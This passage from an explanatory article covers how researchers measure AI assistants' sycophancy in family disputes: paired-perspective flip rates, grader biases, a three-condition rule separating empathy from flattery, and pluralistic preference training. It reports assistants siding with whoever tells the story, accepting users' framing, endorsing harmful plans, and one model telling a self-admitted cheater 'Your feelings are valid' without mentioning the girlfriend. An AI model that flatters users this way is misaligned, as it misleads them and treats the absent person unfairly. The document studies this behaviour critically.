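Three of the four did much worse in the app, and DeepSeek did much better. Some other measures also rose sharply in the app. Claude was indirect in about 64% of its replies, up from 33% through the programming interface, and ChatGPT accepted the user's framing in about 93%, up from 63%. Instructions to be warm and supportive may explain the rise, but the study can't show which feature of the apps was responsible. Klem and Peters cite a review in which 96% of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on programming interfaces, so most published figures don't come from the kind of app Daniel uses.

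Assistants also seem to have improved little since 2025. When tested through the API, ChatGPT-5.3 did about as well as GPT-5 had, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, got a better result from later models. They gave each model the same forum post in the first person and in a neutral third-person version, and compared how much it blamed the writer. A score of 0.5 means no overall shift, and a higher score means that the model blames the writer less in the first-person version. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and the older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. A model can score near 0.5 even if its verdicts change between versions, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

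The two studies used different models and tested different things. Isley and colleagues changed only the grammar of the story, while a paired-perspective test changes who tells it, which also changes the emphasis and the choice of details. A model could ignore who is asking and still side with both Daniel and his father because it believes whichever account it has just read. The cause would be gullibility rather than flattery, but the effect on the father would be much the same.

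Testers can separate the two by writing each pair of accounts twice. In one version, both people report exactly the same facts, so an assistant that backs both has contradicted itself. In the other, each person leaves out whatever makes them look bad, and the assistant passes if it makes clear that it has heard only one side.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, a developer collects 100 disputes, gives the assistant each party's account separately, and asks each time who is right. The assistant sides with whoever gave the account in 40 disputes, sides with the same person both times in 35, and gives no verdict in 25.

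The flip rate is the share of disputes in which the assistant backs whoever is telling the story. Here it is 40%. With 100 disputes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 50%, so another assistant that scored 33% might be no better. With 1,000 disputes, the interval would shrink to about 37% to 43%.

If the developer leaves out the 25 disputes without a verdict, the flip rate is 40 out of 75, or 53%. This figure is the better guide to how far Lena should trust a verdict. The developer could lower the overall rate by making the assistant decline more often, but if it declined at random, the rate among the remaining verdicts would stay at about 53%.

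It helps to compare the assistant with some very bad ones.

| Assistant | Backs the teller both times | Backs the absent party both times | Backs the same person both times | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one in the example | 40 | 0 | 35 | 25 |
| Tosses a coin for each telling | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| Always blames the user | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Never gives a verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

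An assistant that decided by coin toss would side with both tellers in about 25% of disputes, so the 2025 models' average of 48% is bad, and GPT-5's 22% is only slightly better than chance. A coin toss would also blame both tellers as often as it backed both. The assistant in the example never blames both, which shows that it is biased towards users and not just erratic.

The last two assistants both have a perfect flip rate of zero, but both are useless to Lena. A tester can easily catch the one that always blames the user by also counting the disputes in which it backs the absent party both times. The one that never gives a verdict is harder to catch, because the flip rate can't distinguish a fair-minded adviser from an assistant that replies "Only you can decide" to everybody.

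The flip rate can also mislead on a contested moral question, where perhaps nobody is at fault. If the assistant tells Lena she isn't wrong to consider a care home, and tells Marco he isn't wrong to care about the promise, it has supported both of them without contradicting itself. Testers should ask the assistant the same question from each side, such as whether the promise is still binding, and compare the answers.

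### Would Marco recognise his own reasons?

A second measure could be whether the absent person would recognise their own reasons in the assistant's account. Tom faced the same test of moral empathy with his mother.

Testers could recruit pairs of relatives who really disagree. Suppose Lena and her brother Marco disagree about moving their mother into a care home. Before Lena talks to the assistant, Marco privately writes down that they had promised not to, that their aunt died in a bad care home, and that he can't face visiting their mother in an institution. Afterwards, if Lena agrees, he reads what the assistant told her about him and marks which of his reasons it included, which it missed, and any it gave that aren't his. If it mentioned the promise and suggested that he feels guilty, it included one of his three reasons and added one he doesn't hold.

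Expecting a perfect score would be unfair, because Lena never mentioned the aunt. For comparison, a stranger could read the same conversation and write their own account of Marco. The assistant should get credit if it marked its guesses as guesses and suggested that Lena ask Marco. Marco has to write his list before he reads the assistant's account, because he might otherwise accept any reason that makes him look noble.

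An easier version of this test works for views that many people share. Testers could show a reply written for Daniel to 20 grandparents from churches like his parents', and ask whether it explains why baptism matters to them. The grandparents couldn't check a guess about one particular mother, but they would notice if the reply reduced her faith to worrying about the neighbours. A reply of "Only you can decide" would fail both versions because it gives no reasons that the mother or the grandparents could recognise as their own.

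### Who should grade the replies

| Grader | Most useful for | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Forum majorities | Cheap verdicts on ordinary rudeness | They hear one side and apply their own community's norms |
| Users | Whether a reply is one that people would listen to | They favour replies that take their side |
| Counsellors | Signs of danger, and when to challenge someone | They bring their profession's values, and put the client first |
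| Other models | Grading thousands of replies | They may see sycophancy where people don't, or favour their own style |

Forum verdicts are less reliable than their popularity with researchers suggests. In an experiment by Isley and colleagues, participants read posts whose writers were in the wrong according to both the top forum comment and an AI model. 27% of the time, participants still thought the writer wasn't in the wrong.

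Users rate flattering replies higher, as participants did in a study by Cheng and colleagues. The same bias appears in the human preference datasets that developers train on. In advice conversations from three of these datasets, 38% of the preferred replies were validating, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The difference is small, but training could amplify it.

Counsellors know far more about family quarrels than forum members do, but the clinicians Lee and colleagues interviewed were split on whether to agree with a client at all. So several counsellors from different traditions would have to grade each reply, and developers should publish how often the counsellors disagreed.

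Cheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4o's ratings matched the majority of three expert annotators at least 83% of the time. Klem and Peters had two people check GPT-4o's grading of newer models and found much weaker agreement. On framing, even when the two people agreed with each other, GPT-4o agreed with them only 64% of the time. It called 52% of those replies sycophantic, while they called 30% sycophantic. The two people disagreed with each other on about a fifth of all their ratings, so the instructions may partly explain the weak agreement.

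Measuring the flip rate avoids much of this trouble because a grader only has to identify the verdict, not judge the tone. Marco is the best person to grade the account of his own reasons.

### Where empathy ends and sycophancy begins

A grader who judges tone needs a rule for telling kindness from flattery. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. The user must give a cue, such as a belief, an assumption or a self-image; the reply must shift towards it; and the shift must damage what the paper calls epistemic integrity, for example by leaving a premise unexamined, dropping a needed correction, or sounding surer than the evidence allows.

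Suppose Daniel writes, "My father hung up on me. He's always been a bully." The assistant could answer, "That must have hurt. What happened just before he hung up?" This responds warmly to his distress but leaves open whether his father is a bully. "That must have hurt, and it's what bullies do" is no warmer, but it is sycophantic under the rule because it treats Daniel's assumption as fact.

In one of the researchers' examples, ChatGPT shifted in a similar way after a user challenged its suggestion for an academic task. It praised the user's judgement and made an unsupported assumption about what the professor thought, though the professor, like Daniel's father, wasn't there to object.

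In a pilot, three people applied the rule to 48 items. Their agreement on the final label was moderate, at 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed least about whether the user had given a cue (0.46). The rule will be harder to apply to contested moral questions, because graders may disagree about which considerations a reply should include. For example, a churchgoing grader might think a reply to Daniel that never mentions his son's soul leaves out the main point.

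The distinction matters because ELEPHANT's measures can count tact as sycophancy. Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite forum comments to be more "receptive", which means showing that you understand someone's view while still disagreeing with it. The rewrites kept the verdict in 98% of cases but scored much higher on sycophancy. Yet when 200 people compared originals with rewrites, they rated the rewritten forum comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the person asking would be more likely to listen. This held even among participants who thought that person was in the wrong. Rewriting replies written by models raised ratings by only 0.13 points, probably because those replies were already tactful.

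These were expectations, and nobody checked whether anyone actually listened. Still, the result should reassure developers who worry that an assistant must be blunt to be honest.

Asking models for tact can shift their verdicts towards the user, though. When the researchers simply told models to be more receptive, Claude Sonnet 5's score on the first-person test rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's rose from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models first wrote an answer and then reworded it, the scores stayed close to the originals, at 0.48 and 0.50. An assistant that wants to tell Daniel gently that he was unkind should therefore reach its verdict before it works on the wording.

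### Training on more than the user's preferences

Most training is based on which reply the user would like. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) describes training that also takes into account what other people affected by the advice would accept.

Their method starts with a request for advice, such as whether a busy academic may let AI write their conference reviews. A frozen copy of the model lists people with a stake in the answer and keeps the three most relevant, in this case the papers' authors, the conference official who handles the reviews, and the academic's partner. The model being trained writes ten replies, some of them from those people's perspectives. The frozen copy then plays the user and each of the three, any of whom may veto a reply. Training teaches the model to prefer replies that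 nobody vetoed over vetoed ones.

When this was tried on four small models, their endorsement of plans to cause harm fell from 34.4% to 3.4% on average. In paired disputes, the share in which a model judged both tellers not at fault fell from 62.9% to 26.6%. Merely telling a model to consider the other people affected helped less.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also measured needless criticism in two ways. On ordinary forum posts, they counted how often the model blamed writers whom the forum had cleared, and training made this more common. In paired disputes, they counted how often it blamed both tellers. Their main model did this about as often as it cleared both, so its mistakes weren't biased towards criticism.

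That is less reassuring than it sounds, because if the model cleared both tellers in about a quarter of the disputes and blamed both in another quarter, it backed the same person in at most half of them, no better than a coin flip. The model usually repeated its verdict when it was given the same post again, so it wasn't guessing, but its answer still depended heavily on who told the story.

The method can also overshoot and make a model more critical than people are. On general requests for advice, the model endorsed what users had done 83% of the time after one round of training, 70% after two and 45% after three, while people did so about 50% of the time. More rounds might well have made the model far too critical, so a developer has to decide when to stop. Training also led the model to answer as though it were one of the people in the story in 27% of its replies to users who described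 harmful plans. For example, it complained about its own hurt feelings. An extra round of training cut this to 5%.

For comparison, the researchers trained another model to take no stance. When a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend he didn't really love, it replied, "Your feelings are valid", and didn't mention the girlfriend. This is a reason to avoid neutrality that ignores the other person, but not to avoid a neutral assistant that considers her side.

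The method doesn't teach a model to describe Marco accurately. The imagined relatives vote only on whether a reply backs or challenges the user, and the model invents them, perhaps from stereotypes. A developer using the method would still need to check the model's descriptions with some real people in Marco's position.

### Following both people for weeks

All these tests grade what an assistant writes, which may have little to do with how Lena and Marco get along afterwards. The experiments on flattery measured one person's intentions straight after a chat. A better study would follow both people over time.

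Researchers could recruit pairs of relatives or partners in the middle of a moral disagreement. They would first interview each person alone and exclude any pair in which one person is afraid of the other, then randomly assign the rest to four groups. In three groups, one person from each pair would discuss the dispute with an assistant that states its own view, stays neutral or explains the other person's view, depending on the group. The fourth group would do Finkel's short writing task instead, because the Amanda chatbot did no better than that task.

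The researchers would question both people separately after two weeks and again after three months. They would ask whether the two have talked about the dispute, whether either apologised, and whether the other remembers the apology. Each person would try to state the other's reasons, and the other would mark the answer. Each would also rate the relationship and say whether they felt pushed into giving way. Without that last question, the study might count it as a success if Daniel gave in, had his son baptised and resented it for years. Whether the two now agree shouldn't affect any assistant's score.

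The study would need about 390 pairs in each group, or nearly 1,600 pairs in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, such as one assistant improving relationships by 0.2 standard deviations more than another. Relatives who sign up together are probably on better terms than most, so the results might not apply to families who have stopped speaking.

Dropouts would be a more serious problem, because the pairs most likely to leave the study are those who fall out, and losing them would make every assistant look better than it is. The researchers should therefore get permission at the start to contact each person separately, and pay both for the final interview even if they are no longer in touch with each other.
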